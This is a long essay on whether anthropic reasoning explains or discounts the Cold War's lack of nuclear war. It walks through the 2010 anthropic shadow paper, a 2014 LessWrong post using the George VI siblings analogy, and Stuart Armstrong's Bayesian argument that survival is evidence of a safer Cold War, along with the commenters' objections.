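# Does anthropic shadow explain why the Cold War stayed cold? Stuart Armstrong's argument and the LessWrong debate

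## The Cold War question and the 2010 paper on anthropic shadow

The United States and the Soviet Union built large nuclear arsenals during the Cold War, their rivalry from the late 1940s until 1991, but neither fired a nuclear weapon at the other. Most accounts credit deterrence or luck. Another answer comes from anthropic reasoning, which takes into account the fact that one exists as an observer. Its proponents say the outcome should surprise nobody, because a nuclear war would have left nobody, or far fewer people, to be surprised. Some go further and conclude that our survival is no evidence of how dangerous those decades were.

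### The puzzle and the popular answer

*Anthropics doesn’t explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* (KnaveOfAllTrades, 2014) quotes a Facebook user who could not see why a nuclear war never happened. The user would have called one "moderately likely" if asked at the start of the Cold War. This is a guess from the twenty-first century, so it is no evidence of what informed people expected in 1950. But close calls, incidents that could have led to nuclear war but did not, lend it some support. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the London institute Chatham House, lists thirteen such incidents between 1962 and 2002, ten of them before the Soviet Union broke up.

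The best known is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which began when an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, the two superpowers never came closer to nuclear conflict. During the American blockade, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried nuclear torpedoes, mistook practice depth charges for an attack and wanted to fire back. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to wait for orders.

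The second case happened in secret. Shortly after midnight on the night of 25 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought five missiles were far too few for a real first strike and told his superiors, correctly, that it was a false alarm. Lewis and colleagues caution that someone higher up might have reached the same conclusion without him.

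Nobody knows how likely any of these incidents was to end in war. If each of the ten Cold War incidents had an independent one-in-four chance of doing so, the world had only about a 6% chance of coming through all ten. Either the world was very lucky or the one-in-four estimate is too high.

The most-liked reply to the Facebook post offered a way out of this choice. The commenter wrote that, anthropically, you are much more likely to live in a world that never had a full-scale nuclear war. People often make the stronger claim that we could only have found ourselves in a world that survived.

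That reply conflates two questions. The first is what prevented the war, whether the leaders, the weapons, the officers on duty or chance. The second is how dangerous anyone should now think the Cold War was, given that no war happened. A climber who survives a fall cannot explain why the rope held by pointing out that he is alive, but his survival could still be evidence that the rope was strong. Similarly, a person could consistently deny that survival explains why there was no war and still accept it as evidence of how dangerous the Cold War was.

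Two posts by different authors on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing rationality and philosophy, address separate questions about the Cold War. The pseudonymous user KnaveOfAllTrades wrote the 2014 post, which argues that selection does not explain why the Cold War stayed cold, partly by comparing the absence of war with the number of King George VI's siblings. The post is dated 20 August 2014 in *Anthropics*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject. *Anthropics made easy?* (Armstrong, 2018), published on 14 June 2018, argues that survival is evidence of a less dangerous Cold War. Stuart Armstrong had by then written on such problems for years, and is the author of anthropic decision theory (ADT), a proposal to settle them by asking what to do instead of what probability to assign.

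### Selection effects, observers and odds

An ordinary selection effect arises when the method of collecting evidence filters it. The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives the example of a woman who fishes a pond with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, so she learns little or nothing from her catch about how many small fish the pond holds. In an observation selection effect, the evidence is distorted because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

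To reason about such cases, people often imagine themselves as a random draw from a group of observers, called the reference class. Their conclusions depend heavily on who is in it. If it includes everyone who ever lives, a person alive in 2014 could have been someone who died in 1950, but if it includes only people born after the Cold War, every member was bound to observe survival.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) are competing rules for reasoning from your own existence. Under SSA, you reason as if you were drawn at random from all actual observers in your reference class. Under SIA, you treat your existence as favouring hypotheses in proportion to how many observers like you they contain.

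A simple example shows how SIA and SSA differ. Suppose that before learning any history you think war and peace equally likely, and that eight billion people would be alive today after peace but one billion after a war. Under SIA, your existence favours peace by eight to one. Under SSA, with people alive today as the reference class, the odds stay even, because a random member of that class is alive today in either world. The Facebook commenter's "more likely to live in" sounds like SIA, though they may not have had a particular rule in mind.

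The other tool is Bayes's rule, which governs how evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use in terms of odds. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{\Pr(H_1\mid E)}{\Pr(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{\Pr(H_1)}{\Pr(H_2)}\times\frac{\Pr(E\mid H_1)}{\Pr(E\mid H_2)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be two-headed or fair, and it lands heads three times in a row. A two-headed coin always does this and a fair coin does it one time in eight, so the likelihood ratio is 8 and the odds are now eight to one that the coin is two-headed. Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. People who say we can learn nothing from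 survival are in effect claiming a ratio of 1, because anyone looking back was bound to see survival whether the Cold War was safe or dangerous.

### The single-event model

The academic source for this way of thinking is *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), a paper about volcanoes, asteroids and exploding stars. It argues that risk analysts systematically underestimate the danger of natural catastrophes when they rely on past frequencies. Milan Ćirković is an astronomer in Belgrade, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom were then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

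Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe in one stretch of the past. The catastrophe has probability $P$. If it happens, humanity survives it with probability $Q$; if it does not happen, humanity is certain to be here. The evidence $E$ is that we exist today. Humanity can reach the present by two routes: no catastrophe, with probability $1-P$, or a catastrophe and survival, with probability $PQ$. The probability that the catastrophe lies in our past, given that we are here, is the second route's share of the total:

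$$\Pr(\text{catastrophe}\mid E)=\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

Ćirković and colleagues use the example of an eruption on the scale of Toba, the Sumatran supervolcano that may have cut the human population to about a thousand some 74,000 years ago. They suppose that such an eruption has an even chance of happening in a million years ($P=0.5$) and that humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving it ($Q=0.1$). Out of a thousand planets like Earth, 500 would have the eruption, and only 50 of those would still have people. The 500 planets without an eruption would all still have people. So 550 planets would have someone to study the rocks, but people would find traces of an eruption on only 50 of them, or one in eleven. Multiplying the even prior odds by a likelihood ratio of 0.1 gives the same result, odds of one to ten.

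The true chance was 50%, and the survivors' records suggest about 9%. The authors call the ratio of the two numbers the overconfidence parameter:

$$\eta=\frac{P}{\Pr(\text{catastrophe}\mid E)}=\frac{1-P+PQ}{Q}.$$

Here the parameter is 5.5. It rises quickly as events become deadlier. With $P$ still at 0.5, it is 50.5 if the chance of survival is one in a hundred and 500.5 if the chance is one in a thousand, and it grows without limit as $Q$ goes to 0. It is also higher for rarer events. If $P$ is one in a hundred and $Q$ is again 0.1, it is about 9.9.

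The idea behind the paper's title already appears in this model, before the paper turns to a series of disasters. The authors use "anthropic shadow" to mean the range of past catastrophes that no one could find in their own history, and also the underestimate of risk that they say results. They illustrate it with impact craters. Nobody will ever find the trace of a 100-kilometre object that struck Earth within the last million years, because such an impact would have left no one to look. They argue that it would be a mistake to conclude from the missing crater that such objects hardly ever strike.

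The model takes $P$ as given and computes the probability that the catastrophe happened, whereas a real analyst knows the history, more or less, but not $P$. Going from the formula to the warning about underestimates requires assuming that the analyst will estimate $P$ directly from the historical record, and that the analyst's own existence gives no reason to correct that estimate. Thomas disputes this step.

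### Events that nobody survives

When $Q=0$, the formula gives zero for any value of $P$. Survivors find no such event in their past, whether its chance was one in a thousand or 999 in a thousand. Ćirković and colleagues infer that for events certain to extinguish humanity "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Ćirković and colleagues use this point to criticize a well-known argument about the safety of particle colliders. Some physicists had worried that a high-energy collision might tip the vacuum of space into a different state, and that the change would spread outwards and destroy the Earth. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied that cosmic rays strike the Earth's atmosphere and the Moon with far more energy than any accelerator of the near future could reach, and that both bodies have survived about 4.5 billion years of these collisions. Ćirković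 and colleagues object that this survival is no reassurance. A vacuum transition has $Q=0$, so anyone able to check would find the Earth and Moon intact, however often such transitions occur. They find the same mistake in the 2008 safety review of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

The 2010 paper does call another of Hut and Rees's conclusions completely justified, namely that accelerators would add very few risky collisions to those that cosmic rays already produce. If the criticism is right, Earth's survival can't be used to show that the natural rate of catastrophe is low, but other evidence can. In a 2005 paper, Max Tegmark and Bostrom used the ages of planets. If something were sterilising planets at a high rate, observers should mostly find themselves on planets that formed early, before much of the destruction had happened, and Earth formed rather late.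 From this they derived a limit of less than one vacuum transition per billion years within the volume of the Milky Way. Astronomers can also estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole by surveying the stars near the Sun, without relying on Earth's history.

According to the 2010 paper, anthropic shadow affects estimates of how often a hazard occurs when the hazard could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, its frequency is quite uncertain, and the estimates rest largely on records from Earth.

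### From natural hazards to nuclear war

Ćirković and colleagues begin their paper by naming global nuclear war as an example of an existential risk, meaning one that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its prospects. They class it as a man-made risk but focus mainly on natural ones, and they later remark that we can generally learn little about man-made hazards from the statistics of deep history. They do not analyse the Cold War, but other people have applied anthropic shadow to it. For example, Alexey Turchin lists nuclear war among the catastrophes that people may have underestimated because of anthropic shadow.

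The model fits the Cold War less closely than it appears to. $Q$ is the chance that humanity survives at all, and many people expect that a nuclear war between the superpowers would have left a great many survivors. KnaveOfAllTrades points out that the Facebook thread concerned a nuclear exchange, which need not mean extinction. With $P$ at 0.5 and $Q$ at 0.9, the overconfidence parameter is about 1.06, so there is almost no anthropic shadow.

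A survivable war produces a large anthropic effect only if we weight each outcome by its number of observers, as SIA does. The blog post *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, apparently from 2013, takes this approach (MAD is mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side would attack because both would perish). Its author reasons that we oversample the peaceful outcome by the ratio of today's population to the population that a war would have left. If a war would have left a tenth as many people alive today, that ratio is ten, and the arithmetic is the same as for the supervolcano. If it would have left half as many, the ratio is two. The author concludes that the closer the two populations are, the better the evidence that deterrence worked.

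## The 2014 post: why selection is not an explanation

Even if the population arithmetic is right and SIA favours a peaceful past by ten to one, that might not explain why there was peace. KnaveOfAllTrades argued that it doesn't in *Anthropics doesn’t explain why the Cold War stayed Cold*. The post opens with a warning that it "probably overstates my confidence in its thesis" and leaves out arguments that might defeat it. KnaveOfAllTrades half expected readers to criticise it harshly. LessWrong's index lists 12 points and 34 comments, and some of the comments are as good as the post.

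The Facebook reply's popularity bothered KnaveOfAllTrades. It had 17 likes, more than the question itself, and the next most popular explanation had four. KnaveOfAllTrades concedes that people may have liked it to reward cleverness, or to show that they recognised the argument, without thinking it was the true explanation.

### George VI's siblings

The main argument begins with an invented Facebook exchange. Someone is puzzled that King George VI had only five siblings, since at his birth that exact number would have looked moderately unlikely. The top commenter replies that, anthropically, you are much more likely to live in a world where he never had more. People don't normally explain family sizes this way, and KnaveOfAllTrades asks what makes this explanation sillier than the anthropic explanation for the absence of nuclear war.

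The obvious answer is that a nuclear war would have removed the observer and another royal baby would not. The post writes this as two comparisons:

$$\Pr(\text{you exist}\mid\text{no nuclear war})>\Pr(\text{you exist}\mid\text{nuclear war})$$

$$\Pr(\text{you exist}\mid\text{five siblings or fewer})=\Pr(\text{you exist}\mid\text{six or more})$$

It is enough that the war would have changed history so much that you would not be alive in 2014, even if it had not killed you personally.

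KnaveOfAllTrades then goes after the contrast. People treat their own existence as evidence because a good Bayesian conditions on everything she knows, and she knows that she exists. But by this point in the post you also know that George VI had five siblings (the author keeps reminding you). If everything you know goes into the evidence, this goes in too, and

$$\Pr(\text{you exist and know he had exactly five}\mid\text{he had more than five})=0.$$

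If "you" are defined partly by knowing how many siblings you have, a sixth sibling would rule out your existence as completely as extinction would. The same reasoning applies to any fact you know, so if your existence explains the absence of war, it also explains everything else you know. KnaveOfAllTrades expects the objection that extinction removes you entirely, while a sixth sibling changes only a small part of what you know, and answers that "being alive" is a fuzzy human concept and that nobody has said why the line should be drawn there rather than at "alive but slightly different".

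One commenter objected that the probability is small rather than zero, because your state of mind came from reading Wikipedia, and Wikipedia could be wrong. The commenter's more serious objection was that the argument counts the same evidence twice. You have already used Wikipedia to conclude that there were five siblings, and you then use the resulting state of mind as anthropic evidence. A reply agreed and added that in that case the anthropic evidence explains nothing, which was the post's thesis. The response to this was that extinction is different, because there you have not already conditioned on the fact that you wouldn't otherwise exist.

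I doubt that this difference helps the Facebook reply.

We know there was no nuclear war the same way we know about the king's family, from books and from people who were there, so our existence adds nothing on that point either. If our existence is evidence of anything else, it is evidence of how likely a nuclear war was.

Philosophers face the same difficulty with cosmic fine-tuning, the apparent fact that the constants of physics fall in the narrow range that permits life. Elliott Sober argued that a selection effect makes this observation uninformative. Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, replies that Sober's view would force us to reject plainly correct everyday inferences, and attributes the mistake to confusion about what to treat as background when comparing likelihoods. The choice of background also matters for George VI. If we treat his five siblings as background,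 every hypothesis fits them equally well, while if we treat them as evidence, any hypothesis that gives him six siblings has a likelihood of zero. Neither choice explains why his parents stopped at six children.

### A difference in numbers

The second of the post's two comparisons is weaker than it looks. A commenter who imagined George VI with a different number of siblings added in passing that other people would then be asking about them. An extra royal child around 1910 would have slightly changed who met whom and when, and a century later perhaps nobody now alive would have been born. If so, a sixth sibling would have ruled out your being here about as effectively as a war. Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires an appeal to how many observers there are, regardless of who they are.

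Another comment on the 2014 post does this with an experiment in which nobody dies. You are one of 101 people in dark rooms. The organisers have put 100 of them in a "no WW3" group and one in a "WW3" group. They toss a coin, and if it lands heads, they clone a sibling for George VI from his parents' DNA. Then they truthfully tell everyone how the coin landed.

Suppose you learn that there was no clone. That observation would have had zero probability if there had been one, just as in the post's equation. But the odds that you are in the "no WW3" group are still 100 to 1, because the coin toss did not affect the size of either group. The George VI argument therefore does not remove the difference between wars and siblings, since a war changes the number of people who can later ask about it, while an extra prince hardly changes that number.

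The commenter did not claim that this settles the question for the Cold War. In the experiment all 101 people exist, so nobody disputes the odds. But as far as anyone can tell, the Cold War happened only once, so weighing the people in our history against people who might have lived in another one requires a further rule, and SIA and SSA disagree about what it should be. The commenter preferred ADT, which Armstrong defends on the practical ground that agents who follow it can make certain gains.

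Another commenter wrote that anthropic evidence works but wished it didn't, because they would rather some hidden cooperation had prevented the war. Their example was the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget the first waking. "Halfers" say that when she wakes, she should assign a probability of one half to heads, and "thirders" say one third.

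A reply pointed out that a contest between the two has no winner until someone fixes the payoffs. Suppose Beauty gives heads a probability $p$, and a logarithmic rule scores her at every waking. Her expected score is

$$\tfrac12\log p+2\times\tfrac12\log(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p=\tfrac13$. If the rule scores her only once per experiment, the factor of 2 disappears and the best answer is $\tfrac12$. The original commenter thought that the payoff in the nuclear case is a better model of the world, and that this is closer to being scored at every waking. That is a loose analogy, as they admitted. And even if the thirders are right, Beauty only gets a probability out of it. She can think tails twice as likely as heads without having any idea what made the coin land that way.

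### Two world wars that did happen

KnaveOfAllTrades knew that the George VI argument might seem pedantic and gave a second, about consistency. Whatever criterion sets nuclear war apart, other events will meet it too. If the criterion is economic or civilisational collapse, our existence explains why World War III didn't happen, but we still have to explain why the first two world wars did. If it is the number of people alive afterwards, we have to explain why history contains any setbacks at all. We explain those wars and setbacks with geopolitics and economics, but switch to anthropics for nuclear weapons.

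A commenter added that, by the same reasoning, someone born into a Native American tribe should expect to live in a world where Europeans never successfully colonised the Americas. Another reader answered that much stronger ordinary evidence shows that they did. The reply was that this is exactly why anthropics doesn't explain the Cold War.

All this is effective against people who think that selection guarantees a smooth history, but less so against someone who counts observers. Suppose, for illustration, that the Second World War left today's population 3% smaller than it would have been. SIA then favours a past without that war by about 1.03 to 1, and one old newspaper reporting the war is enough evidence to outweigh that. A nuclear war that left a tenth as many people gives a factor of ten, so someone who counts observers can consistently treat the two wars differently. But someone who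 had thought nuclear war 99% likely would, after applying that factor, still expect to find one in the past, at odds of about ten to one.

### Luck, a bad model and a sprinkler

The third argument concerns what the person on Facebook wanted to know. KnaveOfAllTrades sees two possibilities. The peace may have been a coincidence with no cause worth learning about, in which case we can learn little from the failed prediction. Or the person's model may have been wrong because they had overlooked or misjudged something that made war less likely, in which case they would want to find the mistake before it spoiled other predictions. According to the post, the anthropic reply doesn't help with either possibility.

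The post's example is a sprinkler. Someone turns it on next to you, you get soaked, and you demand to know why you are wet. A bystander replies that in every model where you are dry, you don't ask. This is true but useless, because you wanted to hear about the person who turned on the sprinkler, not about your asking, which happened after you got wet.

From this the author concludes more generally that anthropic explanations are "lossy compressions of causal explanations". Given some probabilities for how the world was in 1945, the laws of nature lead to many possible histories. Some end in war and some don't, and different numbers of people live in each. The statement that most observers find themselves after a peaceful Cold War summarizes that whole process but leaves out what made the peaceful histories peaceful, which is where any explanation of the peace must be.

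In the comments, KnaveOfAllTrades described a version of this that was left out of the post. It involves simulating the Cold War from many different starting conditions and checking which factors were associated with a nuclear exchange and which with its absence. This works even if nobody inside the simulations survives. The author recognized a problem with the idea, since your guess about how many simulations would end in war is much the same as your original guess about the real Cold War.

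The compression claim is more convincing than the two claims the post attaches to it. KnaveOfAllTrades says the compression claim is equivalent to a "deep point" about the Doomsday Argument, which infers from our place in the sequence of human births that humanity will probably end fairly soon. The supposed point is that such arguments only restate our priors, so anyone who updates on them is updating on the same thing twice. The post does not show this. KnaveOfAllTrades also says there is no reason to expect an unbiased rule for weighting observers to favour anthropic conclusions, but never examines SIA, which many people defend as such a rule.

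The practical argument also has a gap. Someone who gives the anthropic reply may mean only that the original estimate, "moderately likely", could have been right and that the lack of a war is no reason to revise it, without offering a cause for the peace. That addresses the person's worry about a faulty model, because it implies that they should keep the model. This may be bad advice, but the sprinkler example doesn't show that it is. That depends on whether survival is evidence about the danger.

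### Explaining peace and explaining why we see it

Selection does explain some things. One commenter gave the example that almost any random point in the universe is in empty space, with no star visible, yet we are on the surface of a planet. Selection explains why we find ourselves there, since empty space contains no one to ask the question, but it does not explain how the planet formed. *Are anthropic arguments, legitimate?* makes the same distinction in cosmology. The weaker versions of the anthropic principle specify which conditions the universe had to meet for life to arise, but do not explain how or why it came to meet them.

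According to *What Selection Can and Cannot Explain* (2022), Sober defended a related claim about evolution, that natural selection cannot explain why an individual organism has its traits rather than the same individual having different ones. Other philosophers dispute this for evolution, but the distinction is easy to see in a simpler case. If a basketball team takes only players over two metres tall, the rule explains why everyone on the team is tall, but not why any of them grew that tall.

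In *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, the nuclear equivalent is a demon that kills everyone if a coin lands tails, so anyone who sees the result sees heads. The demon has no influence on the coin. If it kills everyone after only 40% of tails, a fair coin still lands tails half the time, but heads makes up 62.5% of the results that anyone survives to see. The demon changes what survivors see, but something else determines how the coin lands. This is true whether the demon kills everyone after every tails or only some, so the point that selection did not cause the peace doesn't depend on the George VI example.

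The best defence of the Facebook reply in the thread is an attempt to get around this by changing the question. Alice asks why Earth survived the Cold War when it was much more likely not to. Bob calls the question silly. She picked out Earth only because it is her home, and it is her home only because it survived. If Earth had died and a planet called Pandora had survived, someone on Pandora would be asking about Pandora.

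Bob has a good answer if Alice means "our planet", whichever one that turns out to be, but he has not answered her if she means Earth in particular. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* notes the same dispute over why intelligent life evolved here, and rejects the reading on which the question is about this particular planet. Schell (2014), in *Cosmological Fine-Tuning and the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy*, describes a parallel in the debate over fine-tuning and multiple universes, where a prominent objection is that a multiverse makes it likelier that some universe permits life, but no likelier that ours does. Schell tries to answer it by treating the multiverse argument as a case of anthropic reasoning. Bob's difficulty is more basic, because he needs a cause. A galaxy full of nuclear rivalries would make it likely that some planet survives one, but it would not stop a launch on Earth.

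Another commenter on the 2014 post imagined Martian historians asking how humans avoided blowing themselves up. The Martians can't answer that they wouldn't be around to ask if humans had destroyed themselves, because they would be around either way. The commenter concluded that the anthropic answer fails for humans too, because the reason something happened should not depend on who is asking.

The reply was that a planet's survival can be more surprising to outsiders than to its inhabitants. Suppose most planets blow themselves up. Survivors will find ruins on nearly every other planet, so an intact one should surprise them, but they will always find their own planet intact. Being from Earth is evidence that Earth survived, and the Martians lack that evidence. The first commenter thought this mixed up two probabilities. Given what we know now, the probability that we survived is 1, but that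 doesn't affect how likely a war was in 1950.

Both of them are partly right. Humans and Martians can differ in how surprised they are to find Earth intact and still have to give the same account of what Kennedy, Khrushchev and Arkhipov did. But the probability in 1950 is a fact we have to estimate, and what happened afterwards may help us do so.

An example in the thread comes close to making this point. A physicist calculates from known physics that every tiny region of space is almost certain, at every instant, to produce a singularity that spreads at the speed of light and makes life impossible. A commenter answered that the physicist should suspect a mistake. If the theory were true, the physicist would almost certainly be a Boltzmann brain, a mind formed by random fluctuation, whose memories of experiments would be hallucinations and therefore no reason to believe the theory. So the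 physicist is most likely an ordinary human, and the theory is wrong. The commenter counted the absence of the disaster against the theory that predicted it, even though nobody could have observed the disaster. *Anthropics made easy?* uses Bayes's rule to draw the same kind of conclusion about the Cold War.

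## Armstrong's argument: survival is evidence of safety

Before Armstrong criticized anthropic shadow, he took the idea for granted in two LessWrong posts, both published on 4 July 2013.

### The posts of 2013 and 2014

The first, *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, quotes the abstract of the 2010 paper and applies its idea to trends over time. The more recent a disaster was, the smaller it must have been for anyone to be here now, so the worst disasters in our records will tend to be smaller closer to the present, whatever the true risk. Armstrong concluded that we can't rely on the apparent decline.

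Readers who looked for this decline in the crater data found little of it. One pointed out that the empty corner of the 2010 paper's plot stands out mainly because of two large, old craters. After redrawing the plot from a crater database, the same reader was open to the idea but saw only "a faint sign" of it.

The second post, *Caught in the glare of two anthropic shadows*, separates two effects that could produce such a record. Armstrong divides the past into eras. A small disaster prevents a technological civilisation from arising in the era when it strikes, and a large one prevents it in the next era too. People alive now therefore can't find a large disaster in the era just before theirs. Armstrong calls this the standard effect. The lineage effect is that a first civilisation should expect to have appeared fairly soon after a disaster, because if many eras had passed without one, an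 earlier civilisation would probably have arisen.

With two unrelated kinds of disaster, such as meteor impacts and supervolcanoes, the standard effects combine. The lineage effect depends mostly on whichever kind is more frequent. If each has a 1% chance per era, the expected run of calm eras is about 25. If one of them has a 10% chance, the run drops to about five, nearly the same as if the rarer kind did not exist. Armstrong hoped this difference might help estimate how readily civilisations like ours emerge, but thought the real data were probably too poor.

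In *Anthropic signature*, from October 2014, Armstrong suggested a way to detect disasters that had narrowly missed us. He imagined that only a large pandemic during a large recession could destroy civilisation. Survivors would find both large pandemics and large recessions in their history, but never at the same time. Even if the two were causally unrelated, each would seem to prevent the other.

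A commenter, evidently Anders Sandberg, gave the simplest case. Suppose disasters $A$ and $B$ are independent and each has a 50% chance of happening. There are four equally likely histories: neither, only $A$, only $B$, and both. The last leaves no survivors, so for survivors the other three have a probability of one third each. Each disaster then has a probability of $\tfrac13$, and the correlation between them is

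$$\rho=\frac{\Pr(A\text{ and }B)-\Pr(A)\Pr(B)}{\Pr(A)\,(1-\Pr(A))}=\frac{0-\tfrac19}{\tfrac13\times\tfrac23}=-\frac12.$$

The denominator takes this simple form because the two disasters are equally probable. The correlation is not −1 because survivors may have escaped both disasters.

The effect fades quickly as disasters get rarer. If survivors find each kind of disaster in only one period out of a hundred, the correlation is about −0.01, and no historical record is long enough to detect a correlation that small. Another commenter argued that rare disasters give too little data to measure a correlation, but if disasters were common enough to measure, and really independent, the fatal combination could happen soon.

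Sandberg also predicted from the idea that mishaps in nuclear weapons control systems might be less common when the superpowers were most at odds. The two best-known close calls, in October 1962 and September 1983, don't fit this well, since both came at tense times. But they are a poor test, because they are famous partly for happening at such bad moments.

In all three posts, Armstrong reasons from the probability of a disaster to what survivors will find, as in the 2010 single-event model. The Cold War question requires inferring that probability from what survivors have found.

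### What the true statement leaves out

Armstrong made that inference on 1 November 2017, in *Anthropic reasoning isn't magic*. He was answering a set of short dialogues by the LessWrong user Optimization Process. In one, the characters discuss whether surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was relatively safe, and Avery objects that if the world had ended, they wouldn't be standing there to talk about it. Armstrong thought the dialogues were wrong but convincing enough to have fooled him "for a bit".

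Seven months later he opened *Anthropics made easy?* with the same problem, asking whether it is true or false that our survival of the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. Armstrong's answer is "true". Five of the seven people he had asked at or around EA Global, a conference for the effective altruism movement, got it wrong, and he wrote that he had not realised it himself until a few months earlier. The sample is small, but these were people with some interest in catastrophic risk.

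He thinks that people go wrong because Avery's remark is true. If people are talking about the Cold War afterwards, then humanity survived it, however dangerous it was:

$$\Pr(\text{survival}\mid\text{talking, safe})=\Pr(\text{survival}\mid\text{talking, dangerous})=1.$$

In Armstrong's terms, the conversation "screens off" the danger. Once you know that the conversation is taking place, learning how dangerous the Cold War was tells you nothing more about whether humanity survived. It is tempting to conclude that survival likewise tells you nothing about the danger. But that is a different conditional probability, and Bayes's rule gives

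$$\Pr(\text{safe}\mid\text{survival})=\Pr(\text{safe})\times\frac{\Pr(\text{survival}\mid\text{safe})}{\Pr(\text{survival})}.$$

A "safe" Cold War is by definition one that humanity was more likely than average to survive. The fraction is therefore greater than 1, and survival raises the probability that the Cold War was safe.

One comment on the post illustrates this with a thousand worlds in the 1940s. In 500 of them the chance of surviving the Cold War is 499 in 500, and in the other 500 it is 1 in 500. By 2018 about 500 worlds still have people, and all but one are from the safe group.

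In 2020 Armstrong offered a less extreme example. You go into a bunker in 1956 without knowing whether the Cold War is stable, which would mean a 25% chance of nuclear war, or unstable, which would mean a 75% chance. You come out in 2020 and find that there has been no war. The chance of no war was 75% if the Cold War was stable and 25% if it was unstable, so the likelihood ratio is 3 to 1 in favour of stability.

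Armstrong says that his argument doesn't prove the Cold War was stable. Someone who went into the bunker 95% sure that it was unstable should come out about 86% sure. The close calls are separate evidence. Armstrong noted in 2017 that near-misses might make us think the Cold War was more dangerous than we thought, without affecting the point about survival. If that many close calls were four times as likely in an unstable Cold War as in a stable one, they would more than cancel the update from the absence of war.

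He also compared the popular view with an obviously bad argument about losing a lottery. According to that argument, if we had won, no losing version of us would be around to notice, so our loss tells us nothing about the odds of winning. The argument about extinction has the same form, so a defender of the popular view has to explain why the reasoning works when the alternative was death but fails when it was winning the lottery.

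Armstrong later added a notice to the 2018 post, directly below the Cold War argument, saying that the rest is obsolete. In the part he withdrew, he proposed a general method of choosing a prior, updating it on the fact that a being like you exists, and ignoring SSA and SIA. This method has trouble with exact duplicates, because a large enough universe will contain someone with exactly your experiences under almost any theory, so the existence of such a person rules out almost nothing. Armstrong came to think that no theory of anthropic probability works when there are duplicates, and that decision theory is needed instead.

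The notice does not cover the Cold War argument, which assumes only that there is one humanity and that it either survives or doesn't. Some commenters rejected that assumption because they believe our world has many quantum copies.

Armstrong's slogan in 2020 was that anthropics is about priors, not updates. SSA and SIA may disagree about how probable a stable Cold War was before you take the absence of war into account, but both then multiply the odds of stability by three. The bunker makes this easier to accept, because a person inside could live through a war and come out to find ruins, so finding none is ordinary evidence. The popular view, however, is about people whom the war would have killed.

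### Said Achmiz's objection

The sharpest criticism in the comments on the 2018 post came from Said Achmiz, who thought that Armstrong had put the wrong evidence into the formula. Achmiz replaced "we survived" with "we observe that we have survived". Because nobody can observe that they have not survived, Achmiz gave this observation a probability of 1, both overall and on the assumption that the Cold War was safe. Bayes's rule then multiplies the prior by 1, so the observation does not change the probability that the Cold War was safe.

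Armstrong answered that the alternative to $S$ is "we don't observe that we have survived", rather than "we observe that we haven't survived". This alternative is possible because there may be nobody left to observe anything.

He added a case to show that Achmiz's reasoning would prove too much. Suppose a nuclear war would have turned everyone into mutants instead of killing them, and our evidence is that we, as non-mutants, observe that there was no war. Non-mutants could never observe a war, so by Achmiz's reasoning this evidence also has a probability of 1. But in this case there would be observers after a war too, and the unmutated people in a peaceful world plainly have evidence that war was less likely. If this case calls for an ordinary update, the fact that certain people could not have observed the other outcome can't be what blocks the update in the case of extinction.

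Achmiz objected that if mutation makes us different observers, then perhaps we are also different observers from the people we will be a second from now, which is a very strange theory of personal identity. Achmiz claimed only that dead people can't observe things, which is true but does not make the probability of extinction zero. Armstrong replied that he didn't need to decide when two observers count as the same, because an extinction can happen without anyone to see it.

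Another commenter traced the disagreement to when the update takes place. In the example, Bob is born before the Cold War and will survive it unless there is a nuclear holocaust. In 1950 he can't be sure he will ever observe his survival, so he learns something if he does. After the war, he already knows he survived, so hearing it again teaches him nothing. Both calculations are correct, but the second cannot show that survival is uninformative, because it starts from the assumption that Bob knows he survived.

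The same commenter offered a version in which nobody dies. On a game show, a coin flip assigns each group of six contestants to either a dangerous challenge, which a third get through, or a safer one, which half get through. The expected results for one group of each kind are below, with one wrong number from the comment corrected.

| | Safer challenge | Dangerous challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the game | 3 | 2 |
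| Eliminated | 3 | 4 |

Half of all the contestants faced the safer challenge, compared with three out of five of those still in the game. That second proportion would be the same whether the eliminated contestants could be interviewed or had died.

Unlike the game show, the Cold War has no second group. Only one Cold War took place, so nobody can count people from a dangerous Cold War alongside people from a safe one. But the same is true of any one-off event, such as one patient's operation, and doctors still treat the patient's recovery as evidence about how risky the operation was.

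The thread also included a case in which Bob has himself frozen in 1950 and thaws in 2018 without knowing the year. The question was whether he should update when he reads on Wikipedia that the Soviet Union collapsed. One reply pointed out that this is harder than the original problem. Whether Bob wakes at all depends on whether there was a war, so deciding what he should believe on waking, before he reads anything, raises the same difficulties as the Sleeping Beauty problem. The case shows how someone can take survival into account before consciously updating on it, but it does not show that survival is no evidence.

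Someone, apparently Achmiz, also raised a problem with betting. He imagined Bob offering a deal in which Bob receives a dollar if he observes that he has survived, and pays an enormous sum if he ever observes that he hasn't. Bob can safely offer this however dangerous the Cold War is, so his willingness to bet doesn't show how likely he thinks he is to survive.

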